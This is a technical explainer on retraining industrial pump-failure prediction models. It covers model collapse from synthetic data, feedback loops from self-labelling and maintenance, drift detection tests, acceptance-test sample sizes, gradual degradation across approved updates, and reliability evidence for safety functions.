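Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, proved this for a Gaussian with a known mean and ran 10,000 simulations with 100 samples per generation and a starting variance of 1. The variance was 0.05 or less in about 10% of runs after 100 generations and in over 70% after 500. The largest variance after 500 generations exceeded 10,000. They argue that collapse should be judged by what probably happens in a single run, which seems right for a company that has only one sequence of model versions.

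The loss of variance becomes serious after roughly n generations. A generator that the company refits every month to 100,000 of its own readings would lose about 0.1% of the expected variance in ten years. The loss can be much faster for rare faults, which are the main reason to want synthetic data. If the company had only 20 traces of a rare fault and refitted the generator to 20 artificial ones each month, the expected variance would fall to 54% of its original value within a year.

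### Replacing old data or keeping it

So far the company has discarded its real readings after the first fit, which few companies would do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They used linear regression, in which the correct answer is a weighted sum of d features plus random noise of variance σ². The first version learns the weights from T real examples. The next version learns from the first version's predictions for the same inputs, with fresh noise added. Only the labels change from one generation to the next, so strictly this is a result about the label route.

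If each new batch replaces the last, the test error of version k, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × k.

If the batches accumulate, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

and the sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With 20 features and 1,000 examples per batch, the first version has an error of 0.02σ². By version 120 the error is 2.45σ² under replacement and 0.033σ² under accumulation. The difference arises because the newest batch makes up only 1/k of the accumulated data. Its noise has 1/k of the influence on the fit, and 1/k² of the influence on the squared error.

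A larger dataset alone does not keep the error bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered training version k on an entirely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The terms that add up to the error then shrink as 1/k instead of 1/k², so the error grows slowly but without limit. By version 120 it would be about 5.4 times that of the first version.

Accumulating data limits the damage, but the error still rises by up to 64%, so the company would have done better to keep the first version in service. This is unsurprising, because the theory assumes that only the model changes, which leaves no reason to retrain. Real operators retrain because of drift, and drift makes old data harmful. If the contractor fits new bearings, ten years of records from the old ones will keep the model fitted to a relationship that no longer exists.

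### Sample growth, weighting and regularity

Later work has asked how little a company can get away with. Xu and colleagues studied the case in which each version trains only on samples from the last, but the number of samples grows. For the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, if generation t draws cₜ times the original n samples, the expected squared error in the long run is

(1/n) × (1 + 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + …).

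With a constant number of samples, this sum grows without limit. If the number doubles each generation, the error never exceeds 2/n. The error also stays bounded if the sample size grows as t to any power above 1, provided the estimates are unbiased. In an example where every estimate erred in the same direction by 1/√(sample size), the power had to exceed 2. At a rate of t², version 120 would need 14,400 times as many samples as the first, which is infeasible on a microcontroller and wasteful elsewhere. But such growth is needed only if the number of generations is unlimited. A system with 120 versions can use a large fixed sample.

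Mixing in new real data is more practical. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, assumed that the operator cannot keep old real data, for instance because a privacy law limits how long it may store them. Each round brings n new real examples and m synthetic ones from the previous version. The fit gives the real examples a total weight w and the synthetic ones 1 − w. For a Gaussian, the error of the variance estimate stays finite only if

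w > 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)),

which is about 1% when m is 100. Avoiding collapse in this sense therefore takes very little real data. Getting the most accurate estimate takes more. If k = n/m, the best constant weight for the mean is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2.

The best weight for the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, when there are equal amounts of real and synthetic data. With ten synthetic readings for every real one, the best weight is 0.27, whereas pooling all the readings equally gives the real ones a weight of 0.09. At this ratio, pooling cuts the mean's squared error to 52% of the error from using the latest real batch alone, and the best weight cuts it to 27%.

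The synthetic readings help because they carry some information from real batches the operator has discarded. If the pump company can keep those batches and they're still relevant, it should use them instead. Weighting also requires the company to know which records are synthetic, so it must mark each record's origin when it enters the database. He et al. found the same weighting formula, for large samples, in a family of models that includes logistic regression, with the previous version of the model supplying the labels.

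All these calculations use simple models, and one might hope that accumulating data protects any model that learns well from real data. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that it does not. They studied maximum likelihood when each version adds n samples to everything collected before. Their positive result requires that:

- different parameters give different distributions, and the range of possible values does not depend on the parameters;
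- the log-likelihood is smooth, so that a small change in the parameters cannot produce a huge change in the distribution;
- the data carry information about every parameter.

Under these conditions, every version stays close to the truth with high probability if n grows at least as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of versions. For large enough n, the bound on the error is on the order of 1/√n and does not depend on the number of versions. This bound holds even as the share of real data approaches zero.

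They also built a family of distributions in which the first fit is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, even when all the real data is kept. The first fit leaves a tiny probability, on the order of 1/n, in a region that contains no real data. Among n synthetic samples, there is a fair chance that one falls in that region, and if one does, the second fit puts a tall, narrow spike on it.

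Barzilai and Shamir call the construction artificial and doubt that a counterexample is possible without such abrupt behaviour. They also think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. The theorem's constants depend on the model, though, so the pump company can't use it to work out how many samples a particular network needs. A simulator with a fitted maximum vibration breaks the condition on the range of values. It may still work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

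### When the model supplies the labels

Model-generated labels cause a problem that neither accumulating data nor using larger samples will fix. The company has 1,000 real outcomes for the reading that signalled a 17% risk of failure after the bad batch of seals, and 170 of them were failures. It now stops waiting 30 days for outcomes and lets the model label 1,000 more such readings every month. The model labels all of them healthy, because that is the more likely outcome each time.

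The risk estimated from the training data is 8.5% after one month and 1.4% after eleven. It keeps falling toward zero even though the company has kept every real label. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied a regression in which the labels contained random noise around the model's prediction, and the noise largely averaged out. Here, every error lowers the estimate. The company could instead draw each label at random, with a 17% chance of "failure", and the estimate would stay near 17% on average. But the new labels would contain no information that the model lacked, so there would be little point in collecting them.

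Developers often keep only the labels about which the model is most confident. This removes many doubtful labels but keeps the model's confident mistakes. After a change of bearings, for example, a model trained on the old type may be highly confident that a reading of 4 mm/s is safe. It will label such readings safe, and the next version, trained on those labels, will be even more confident, although nothing in the process depends on how the new bearings behave.

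Refitting a model to its own predictions can also degrade it when those predictions are noise-free. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of models trained with a penalty on complexity and then repeatedly refitted in this way. The first few rounds can help by reducing overfitting, but further rounds make the model too simple, and eventually its predictions shrink to zero.

Training on real outcomes breaks the cycle, and a few may be enough. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even minimal feedback from real outcomes substantially reduced the risk of collapse. The pump company gets such feedback from breakdowns if it waits for them and records them properly.

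### Losing the relevant variables

Generated labels can also do damage earlier in training. When a system has thousands of candidate variables, developers often rank them by how strongly each is related to the labels and fit the model to the top few. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that relevant variables can drop out when each version of the model labels the data for the next, an effect they call screening collapse.

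The theory uses a linear model with more variables than training examples. With p uncorrelated variables and r examples per generation, an average of r/p of the remaining signal survives each generation. If there are half as many examples as variables, about 0.1% of the original signal is left after ten generations. If the generated labels contain no noise, the ranking of variables eventually becomes random. If 5 of 1,000 variables matter and the company keeps the 50 ranked highest, each relevant variable then has a 5% chance of being kept, and the chance of keeping all five is about 1 in 4 million.

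Once the ranking has removed a variable, that version of the model can never use it, even if the company then fits the model to perfect labels. A remaining variable can partly replace a removed one if the two are correlated. But correlation can also push irrelevant variables above relevant ones in the ranking, and a larger sample will only make that wrong order more certain.

Keeping a fixed fraction of real labels preserves some of the original signal, but noise can still hide it if the sample stays small. Accumulating data also increases the sample size. It works if the relevant variables still rank first under the pooled labels, which depends partly on the first batch of real data.

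Zhang and Chen tested these ideas on a dataset of 71 observations with 4,088 gene-expression measurements each, using a nonlinear model to produce the labels. Across 100 random splits of the data, all three ranking methods drifted away from the variables they had chosen with real labels, and prediction error on real outcomes rose. Using real labels for half the observations helped, but how much depended on the method. Accumulation gave the lowest error when the final model also trained on generated labels, but it preserved the choice of variables less reliably for one of the three methods.

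This effect matters little for a pump with one sensor and a dozen features, but a plant with hundreds of data streams and a few dozen recorded failures is closer to the case the theory describes. Gene data differ from machine data, and the size of the effect in sensor data is still unknown.

### When actions change the outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the theory of the action route in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their example, a bank charges more interest to a borrower it rates as high-risk, which makes default more likely. A pump alarm usually makes the predicted failure less likely, because a crew that responds in time prevents it.

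Let θ stand for the parameters of a version and D(θ) for the distribution of readings and outcomes while that version is in use. Monthly retraining is then the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ).

A version of a model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that deploying it produces returns the same version. It is performatively optimal if no other version, when deployed, would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce. A version can have either property without the other.

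Whether retraining settles depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable version if

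ε < γ/β.

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable version by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

A group of pumps with identical readings illustrates the condition. Without service, 60% of them would fail. The company services a share equal to the predicted risk, so when the model predicts 60%, the company services 60% of the pumps and 24% of the whole group fails. The next version predicts 24%, the company services fewer pumps, and 45.6% fail. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.6, so the predictions converge, in this case to 37.5%. That is the correct failure rate under this maintenance policy, but a planner who wants to know the rate without service needs a different figure, which is still 60%.

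Now suppose that all of these pumps would fail without service, and that the company services the whole group whenever the predicted risk is at least 50%. One version predicts failure, crews service every pump, and the records show no failures. The next version therefore predicts no failures, crews service none of the pumps, and every pump fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same alternation, in which no stable version exists. A tiny change in the prediction at the threshold changes every outcome, so no finite ε describes the system. Most alarms have a threshold, so this case is not unusual.

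Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats the condition and the warning. The loss of a neural network does not generally have the required curvature in the network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of the network's predictions. This suits pumps better, because crews respond to alarms, not to the model's weights. With finite samples, the original guarantee for full retraining requires ε to be below half of γ/β, and the number of samples needed rises exponentially with the number of measured variables.

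The assumption that the same version always brings about the same data is the hardest to accept for IoT systems. New bearings violate it, and so does maintenance itself, because a pump that gets a new bearing in March still benefits from it in December, when a different version is running. Stability is also a modest goal, because a stable version only has to predict well on the data it brings about, regardless of how many pumps break down.

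### What the pump log records

In one month, 200 of the 10,000 pumps would fail without intervention. In this simplified example, the model flags 160 of them and no others. Crews service all 160 in time, so the maintenance system labels their readings "healthy" even though the model flagged them correctly. The log therefore shows 40 failures, a rate of 0.4% instead of 2%.

Anyone comparing this log with last year's would see a fall in P(y) and might conclude that the pumps had improved. Tests based on the log also give wrong results. The model actually made 40 mistakes, an accuracy of 99.6%, while a model that never raised an alarm would have made 200, an accuracy of 98%. In the log, however, the working model appears to have raised 160 false alarms and missed all 40 failures, which gives it an accuracy of 98%. The model that never raises an alarm scores 99.6% on the same data, so an acceptance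 test would rank it above the working model.

Old records delay the damage. Suppose the company has a year of data from before the model existed, in which 160 pumps a month had these readings and all of them failed. Each month with the model adds 160 cases recorded as healthy. After a year the recorded risk has fallen to 50%, and a month later it is lower still. If the alarm threshold is 50%, the alarms then stop, and 160 more pumps fail the following month. Those failures push the recorded risk back up and the alarms resume. The cycle then repeats, even though no one has made an obvious mistake.

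The remedy is to log the interventions. How much this repairs depends on what the crew writes down:

| What the company trains on | Failures counted | Rate | Label of the 160 serviced pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log as kept | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | Healthy |
| The log without serviced pumps | 40 of 9,840 | 0.41% | None |
| The log with the condition of each removed bearing | 200 of 10,000 | 2% | Would have failed |

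If the company records when a crew services a pump after an alarm, it can remove 160 false labels, which stops the model from learning that dangerous readings are safe. But the failure rate in the data hardly changes, because this also removes the pumps most likely to fail. A model trained only on the remaining pumps would also have no recent examples of the failures it used to catch.

Recording the condition of each removed bearing restores both the failure rate and the labels, as long as the crew can tell which bearings would have failed within 30 days. If they mistake 16 of the 160 failing bearings for sound ones, the measured rate is 1.84%, which is still much closer to the true rate than 0.4%. Inspection matters even more when the model raises false alarms. If it had also flagged 40 sound pumps, engineers with just a log of services could conclude only that between 40 and 240 pumps would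 have failed.

The problem is harder for a controller because there is no removed part to inspect. If a speed controller always slows a pump down above 60 °C, the log may record every command accurately but contain no example of a pump running at full speed above that temperature. The company would have to run a pump that way deliberately, under supervision, to find out what happens.

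## Theory of detecting drift and accepting a new version

Running a pump at full speed under supervision gives the company an outcome that its log would never contain. The company also needs such outcomes to detect when the model version in service has stopped working and to check that the next version is good enough to replace it. Statistical tests exist for both, but each test's guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the most informative tests need labels.

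### Comparing new readings with old ones

The simplest drift detector is a two-sample test, which compares readings from the training period with recent ones. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every vibration level, it computes the share of old readings and the share of new readings below that level, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. An alarm follows if the gap exceeds a threshold. For two samples of n readings each, the threshold at the 1% level is about

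1.63 × √(2/n).

With 500 readings in each sample, the alarm threshold is 0.103. The test would raise an alarm if 60% of the old readings were below 3 mm/s but only 49% of the new ones were.

If nothing has changed, a single test raises a false alarm with a probability of about 1%. This guarantee assumes that the readings are independent. Readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so 500 of them may contain only as much information as five independent ones, and the false alarm rate will then be far higher than 1%.

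The test needs no labels, and 500 reference readings fit in about 2 kB, so even a small device can run it. However, it reacts to any change, harmful or not. With a million readings in each sample, the threshold falls to 0.0023, and the change caused by an ordinary warm week will exceed it.

### Adding up the errors

A cumulative-sum test watches the model's errors instead. For each pump failure, let e be 1 if the model missed it and 0 if the model caught it. The test keeps a running sum

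Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Suppose the model normally misses 20% of failures and the company wants to know if this rises to 40%. It sets k halfway between, at 0.3. While the model misses 20%, the sum tends to fall by 0.1 per failure and stays near zero. At 40% it tends to rise by 0.1 per failure, so with h = 5 the alarm comes after roughly 50 failures. A fleet with 200 failures a month, counting those that crews prevented, produces that many in about a week.

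This test guarantees an average time between false alarms, roughly a year in this example, but a false alarm is certain eventually. Raising h increases the detection delay proportionally and the time between false alarms exponentially, so an operator who can accept slower detection can make false alarms very rare.

The labels also have to be right. A log that records serviced pumps as healthy would mislead a detector that also counts false alarms.

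### ADWIN

To choose k, the company has to know the normal error rate and decide what size of change matters. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a detector, ADWIN, that does not need the user to guess how fast things change. It works as follows:

1. Add the newest result to a window of recent results.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages. Repeat this for the other possible splits.
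3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold for any split, drop the oldest results and check again.

The threshold is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

If each part has 500 results and δ = 0.01, then m is 250 and 4n/δ is 400,000, whose logarithm is 12.9. The threshold is √(12.9/500) = 0.16, so the observed error rate has to move by about 16 percentage points, for example from 20% missed failures to 36%, before ADWIN reacts.

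If the true error rate is constant, the chance of a false alarm at any one step is at most δ. If the true rates in the two parts differ by more than twice the threshold, here 32 points, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at least 1 − δ. Changes between 16 and 32 points may or may not trigger this. Because ADWIN tests many splits, it can detect a large change early. With 900 older results and 100 newer ones, a difference of 27 points is enough.

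Only 2% of the pumps fail each month, so missing every failure would add at most two percentage points to the model's overall error rate. ADWIN with these windows would not react, because it detects only changes of at least sixteen points. The company therefore has to run ADWIN on the failures alone. At 200 failures a month, two parts of 500 results each take five months to fill.

Storing and splitting a long window would take a lot of time and memory on a small device, so Bifet and Gavaldà also developed ADWIN2, a version that needs less of both. According to Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023), error-based detectors are good at finding changes but tend to raise many false alarms. Their performance on real sensor data has to be tested in experiments.

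### Tracking the risk of a version in service

If the company ran a test with a 1% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents tests that an operator can check as often as they like without increasing the false-alarm rate.

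Before release, the operator estimates the model's risk (its expected loss) and an upper limit for it. In service, the operator calculates a lower limit for the current risk and updates it with every new label. An alarm goes off when this lower limit exceeds the earlier upper limit by more than a tolerance, such as 5 points. A warm summer that changes the readings but not the risk should therefore not set off an alarm.

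The lower limits have to hold on every day at once. A simple way to achieve this is to divide a total false-alarm probability of 1% among the days, giving day t a share proportional to 1/t². Day 365 then gets a probability of about 5 in 100 million, but its margin of error is only 1.9 times as wide as for a single 1% test on the same data, because the margin depends on the square root of a logarithm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use more efficient limits called time-uniform confidence sequences.

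Newer work tries to reduce the number of labels needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference, in which an operator estimates the loss on many unlabelled cases from predicted labels, then uses a small labelled sample to correct the average error of these estimates. The method tests whether the average risk since deployment has risen too far, and it also limits the probability of a false alarm.

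A miss rate averaged since deployment responds slowly to a late change. If a version misses 20% of failures for 24 months and 50% for the next three, its average is only 23%. Monthly retraining avoids this problem because monitoring starts again with each version. But each version has only about 200 failures to judge it by. False alarms also add up, since a 1% chance per version gives 1.2 expected false alarms over 120 versions.

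Other sequential tests are designed to detect when a change occurs. In the 2023 paper *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, the expected detection delay is inversely related to how much the loss has risen, so a slight deterioration can go undetected for a long time, even though a sudden collapse is found quickly.

| Method | What it compares | Guarantee | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
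| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Old and new readings | False-alarm probability of one test | None |
| Cumulative sum | Errors with an allowed rate | Average time between false alarms | For every result |
| ADWIN | Older and newer parts of a window | Limits on false alarms and missed changes at each step | For every result, if it watches errors |
| Risk tracking | Risk in service and before release | Probability of any false alarm, however long it runs | For all cases or a sample |

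### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose the company runs one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test a day on each of its 10,000 pumps, at the 1% level. Without any drift, it will get 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms a day on average. If ten pumps do change on a given day and the test detects nine of them, only about 8% of that day's alarms are genuine. A maintenance team that investigates every alarm will soon stop taking them seriously.

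Testing each pump at a level of one in a million would reduce this to one false alarm every 100 days. For 500 readings, the threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.17, so the company would miss some smaller changes. Waiting for three alarms in a row, as in the rule Valli V and Ji tried, gives the same one-in-a-million rate when each window is tested at the 1% level, but only if successive windows are independent. A heatwave that shifts one window will usually shift the next two as well.

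The company could also pool the readings and run one test a day for the whole fleet. That test would easily detect the heatwave, but a single broken sensor would barely change the pooled distribution.

### What unlabelled readings cannot reveal

Suppose the contractor fits new bearings and the distribution of vibration readings, P(x), stays the same. Before the change, 10% of pumps with a reading of 4 mm/s failed within 30 days, and now 40% do. Any calculation that uses only readings has the same distribution of results before and after the change. A detector that uses only readings and has a 1% false-alarm rate therefore has a 1% chance of raising an alarm after the change, however many readings it collects.

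Monitoring the model's predictions or its confidence also does not help, because the model calculates both from the same readings. The argument applies to every possible detector.

Monitoring without labels can work if the company knows what kind of change to expect. For example, the poor batch of seals raised the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Suppose a warning signal appears in 10% of failing pumps and 1% of healthy ones. Its overall frequency then rises from 1.09% to 1.18%. If the company knows that failing pumps vibrate as before, it can calculate the new failure rate from this rise and update the risk for pumps that show the signal.

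A hot summer could cause the same rise by making the pumps run harder, in which case a pump with the signal would be as likely to fail as before. The frequency of the signal cannot show which explanation is right. A second sensor, such as a thermometer, might make one of them more plausible, but it would not show how often these pumps fail.

A few labels can reveal a change in risk that a million unlabelled readings would miss. In the bearing example, the company could randomly choose 100 pumps with a reading of 4 mm/s and record which ones fail. If the risk is still 10%, the chance of 20 or more failures is about 0.2%. If the risk has risen to 40%, 20 or more are almost certain. This test works only if crews don't service the pumps before the outcome is known, or if they can tell from the removed parts whether a pump would have failed.

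### How many labels an acceptance test needs

When an alarm or the calendar leads to a new version, the company has to measure how good it is. Hoeffding's bound gives a sample size that works for any error rate. If p is the true error rate and p̂ is the rate on n independent test cases, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives

n = ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

The company needs about 26,500 labelled cases to estimate the error within one percentage point with 99% confidence (ε = δ = 0.01). A tolerance of five points requires only 1,060, because the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance.

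A fleet of 10,000 pumps produces 26,500 outcomes in under three months, but only 200 failures a month. The company cares about the share of failures that the model misses, and it would need 11 years to collect 26,500 failures. Even with a tolerance of five points, it would need more than five months of failures. A company that retrains monthly cannot test each version this precisely on new failures alone, so it will want to reuse one test set many times.

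*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate the size of a test set that will be reused. The ease.ml/ci system runs an acceptance test whenever a developer submits a new model, and alerts the developer when the test set has been used too many times and must be replaced. If the company chooses 12 versions in advance, any of the 12 estimates might be wrong, so each is allowed a twelfth of the permitted error probability. Replacing δ with δ/12 in the formula gives about 38,900 cases.

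The test set must be larger if developers see whether each version passed before they build the next one, because they can keep changing a model until it happens to suit the test set without improving in the field. With only pass or fail as feedback, there are 2 possible histories after one test, 4 after two, and so on. Over 12 tests, developers could submit a different version after each possible history, which makes 4,095 possible versions in total, so ease.ml/ci divides δ by 2¹² = 4,096.

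| How the company tests 12 versions | Labelled cases |
|---|---|
| One test set, all versions fixed in advance | 38,900 |
| One test set, each version may depend on earlier results | 68,100 |
| A new test set for each version | 467,000 in total |

These figures use the two-sided bound above. Renggli and colleagues use a one-sided bound, which gives slightly smaller numbers. The figure of 68,100 holds only if the developers learn nothing beyond pass or fail. If they see the score or the cases the model got wrong, they can adapt much faster.

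Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise in which developers see the results, but the company replaces the test set as soon as a version passes. The set can then be as small as it would be if all the versions had been fixed in advance, because every version tested earlier on the same set must have failed. This suits a test that few versions pass. A pump company that expects to approve a version every month would need a new test set every month.

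### Labelling only the disagreements

The company can save many labels by comparing the new version with the old one instead of measuring each separately. Suppose the two versions disagree about 100 of the 10,000 pumps, and the new one is right about 70 of these and the old one about the other 30. The new version's accuracy is then (70 − 30)/10,000, or 0.4 percentage points, higher. The other 9,900 pumps do not affect the difference, and finding where the versions disagree takes no labels.

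Comparing two versions also takes fewer test cases when they rarely disagree, because the difference between them varies little from case to case. Renggli and colleagues calculated the reduction for 32 versions fixed in advance, a tolerance of one percentage point and 99.99% reliability. When successive versions disagreed on at most 10% of cases, the required test set fell from about 267,000 cases to 29,000. If only the cases on which they disagreed were labelled, each new version needed about 2,200 labels.

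The system was tested on eight successive models that a developer had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. The standard bound would have required more than 44,000 labels for a tolerance of two points, but the system worked with the competition's 5,509. It selected the seventh model over the eighth, and the test scores supported that choice, although the developer would have preferred the eighth.

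Checking only the cases where the two versions differ saves work but misses mistakes that both make. If neither version detects that a pump with new bearings is failing, their results match and nobody inspects the case. Renggli and colleagues also assume that the cases keep coming from the same distribution, and they list the inability to detect drift as a limitation of their system. An operator that retrains because of drift should therefore also check some cases where the versions give the same result.

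### Losing a point at a time

Many acceptance tests allow a new version to be slightly worse than the old one. A non-inferiority test checks whether the new version is worse by no more than a fixed margin. This tolerance is reasonable for a single update, since no test can show that two versions are exactly equal, and a small loss may be worth accepting for a model that needs less memory.

Small losses can add up over repeated updates. If the model catches 80% of failures and each update is allowed to lose up to one percentage point compared with the previous version, 12 updates can reduce the figure to 68%, even if every test gives the right answer. Losing all 12 points is the worst case, because a version that is exactly one point worse passes a test at the 5% significance level only about one time in 20. However, a version that is half a point worse may pass most of the time if the test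 set is large.

Drug regulators know this problem as bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for the kind of advance approval that the FDA was then considering. In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model detects) or specificity (the share of healthy cases that it does not flag), and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next, and the margin was five points.

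When each new version had to match only the last approved one, the policy approved about ten versions in 200 rounds, counting the original. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity fell by almost as much. When each new version had to match the original, sensitivity ended at 77.9%.

A fixed reference version therefore stops the slow decline. With a margin of one point, the pump model could never fall below 79% this way, however many updates the company made. But a fixed reference does not protect later improvements. Feng and colleagues also simulated versions that improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The policy that compared each version only with the original eventually approved nearly all of them, good and bad, approving 43 in total, and final sensitivity was 74.9%. Policies that compared each version with all previously approved versions reached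 79.9%.

Comparing each proposed update with every approved version, and limiting the total chance of bad approvals over a period, therefore handled both cases. This method delayed some good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3%, against 77.1% for comparison with the last approved version. The lower sensitivity seems acceptable for a pump model.

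Drift weakens all of these policies. In another simulation, the proposed versions were worse on average but better at certain times, as a pump model suited to summer might be. The stricter policy approved some of them, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% without updates. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), repeats that the earlier protection against bio-creep requires identically distributed data over the whole period, and looks for policies that can handle changing data.

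A fixed reference can also become too easy to match. Suppose new bearings reduce the first version's catch rate from 80% to 50%. If the company accepts any version that scores no more than one point below the first on current data, a version that catches 49% of failures will pass. The company also needs an absolute minimum, such as 75% of failures for each type of bearing. If no version can reach it, the company should go back to inspecting those pumps by hand.

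### Thirty thousand demands without a failure

Acceptance tests with a tolerance of one point are too coarse for a model with a safety function. Suppose the company lets the model stop a pump when a burst is imminent. Each time the pump must stop is called a demand, and the company wants to claim that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands.

If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the company needs enough failure-free demands that a model with p = 1/10,000 would have had at most a 5% chance of surviving them:

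n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956.

That is about 30,000 demands. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400. The formula assumes that demands are independent and resemble those in real use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, a 2022 paper, argues that independence need not be assumed, but the demands must still resemble those in real use.

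If each of the 10,000 pumps has one such demand a year, collecting the evidence takes three years. A version that is in use for one month receives about 830 demands. Even if it handles them all, the company can claim only that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 280 demands. The company could replay recorded demands to each new version, but recordings cannot show how the pump would have responded to a different command.

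IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, recommends statistical testing. But it recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. It would therefore help greatly if the 30,000 demands that one version handled also counted as evidence of the next version's reliability.

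### How much evidence survives retraining

IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions, so strictly, none of an old version's record counts towards accepting a new version. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain this rule in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* and find it too strict, because small changes rarely reduce reliability drastically. The old record is still relevant, but it is difficult to say how relevant.

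In a paper on replacing software with a system believed to be better, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give a cautious way to calculate it. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the old system's probability of failure is known to be p, the new system's expected probability of failure, before any tests, is at most

(1 − c) + c × p.

The first term covers the worst case, in which the new system fails every time. With p = 1/10,000 and c = 99%, the result is about 1 in 100, so one per cent of doubt about the retraining makes the claim 100 times weaker.

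This is extremely pessimistic, but a few tests of the new system quickly improve it. In the next example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The table gives the highest expected probability of failure for the new system. The first row is calculated from the formula of Littlewood and colleagues.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse |
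|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Ten successful demands rule out most of the disastrous possibilities, and a thousand bring the figure close to 1 in 1,000. More testing never brings it lower, because the assessor has said only that the old system is probably at least that good and the new one probably no worse. A cautious calculation therefore puts both at exactly 1 in 1,000.

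Littlewood and colleagues show that the limit disappears if the assessor has enough confidence that the old system might be perfect. That confidence may be reasonable for a short program with a precise specification, but it is hard to justify for a model fitted to noisy vibration data, because a failing pump can give the same readings as a healthy one.

An assessor who knows more about the old system can describe its reliability with a full probability distribution, and might then use that distribution as the starting point for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. In one of their examples, the old system's expected probability of failure is about 1 in 1,000 and the new system has handled 100,000 demands without a failure. Reusing the old distribution gives an expected probability of about 0.9 in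 100,000, while the cautious calculation gives 2.6 in 100,000. The first figure is lower because reusing the distribution treats the new system's successes as evidence that it is much better than the old one, which the assessor never claimed.

The conclusion then depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has quantified it. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have made systems less reliable. Frequent retraining helps because it produces a long record of such changes. If 3 of the company's last 60 versions were worse than their predecessors, 95% would be a reasonable starting value for c, as long as the procedure has stayed the same and the company could measure which versions were worse.

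Confidence also declines over a series of updates. If the company is 99% sure each month that the new version is no worse than the last, after 12 updates it can be only 88% sure that the latest version is no worse than the first. Testing each version directly against the first avoids this decline, just as it avoids bio-creep.

Another option is to keep the old version running beside the new one and stop the pump if either signals a stop. Salako and colleagues use the same reasoning for an added safety monitor: the combined system can fail only on demands where the old version would also have failed. The old version's 30,000 demands then count almost in full as evidence for the combined system, although the extra software might interfere with the old version. Running both versions requires enough memory for both and causes more false alarms, since either can stop a healthy pump.

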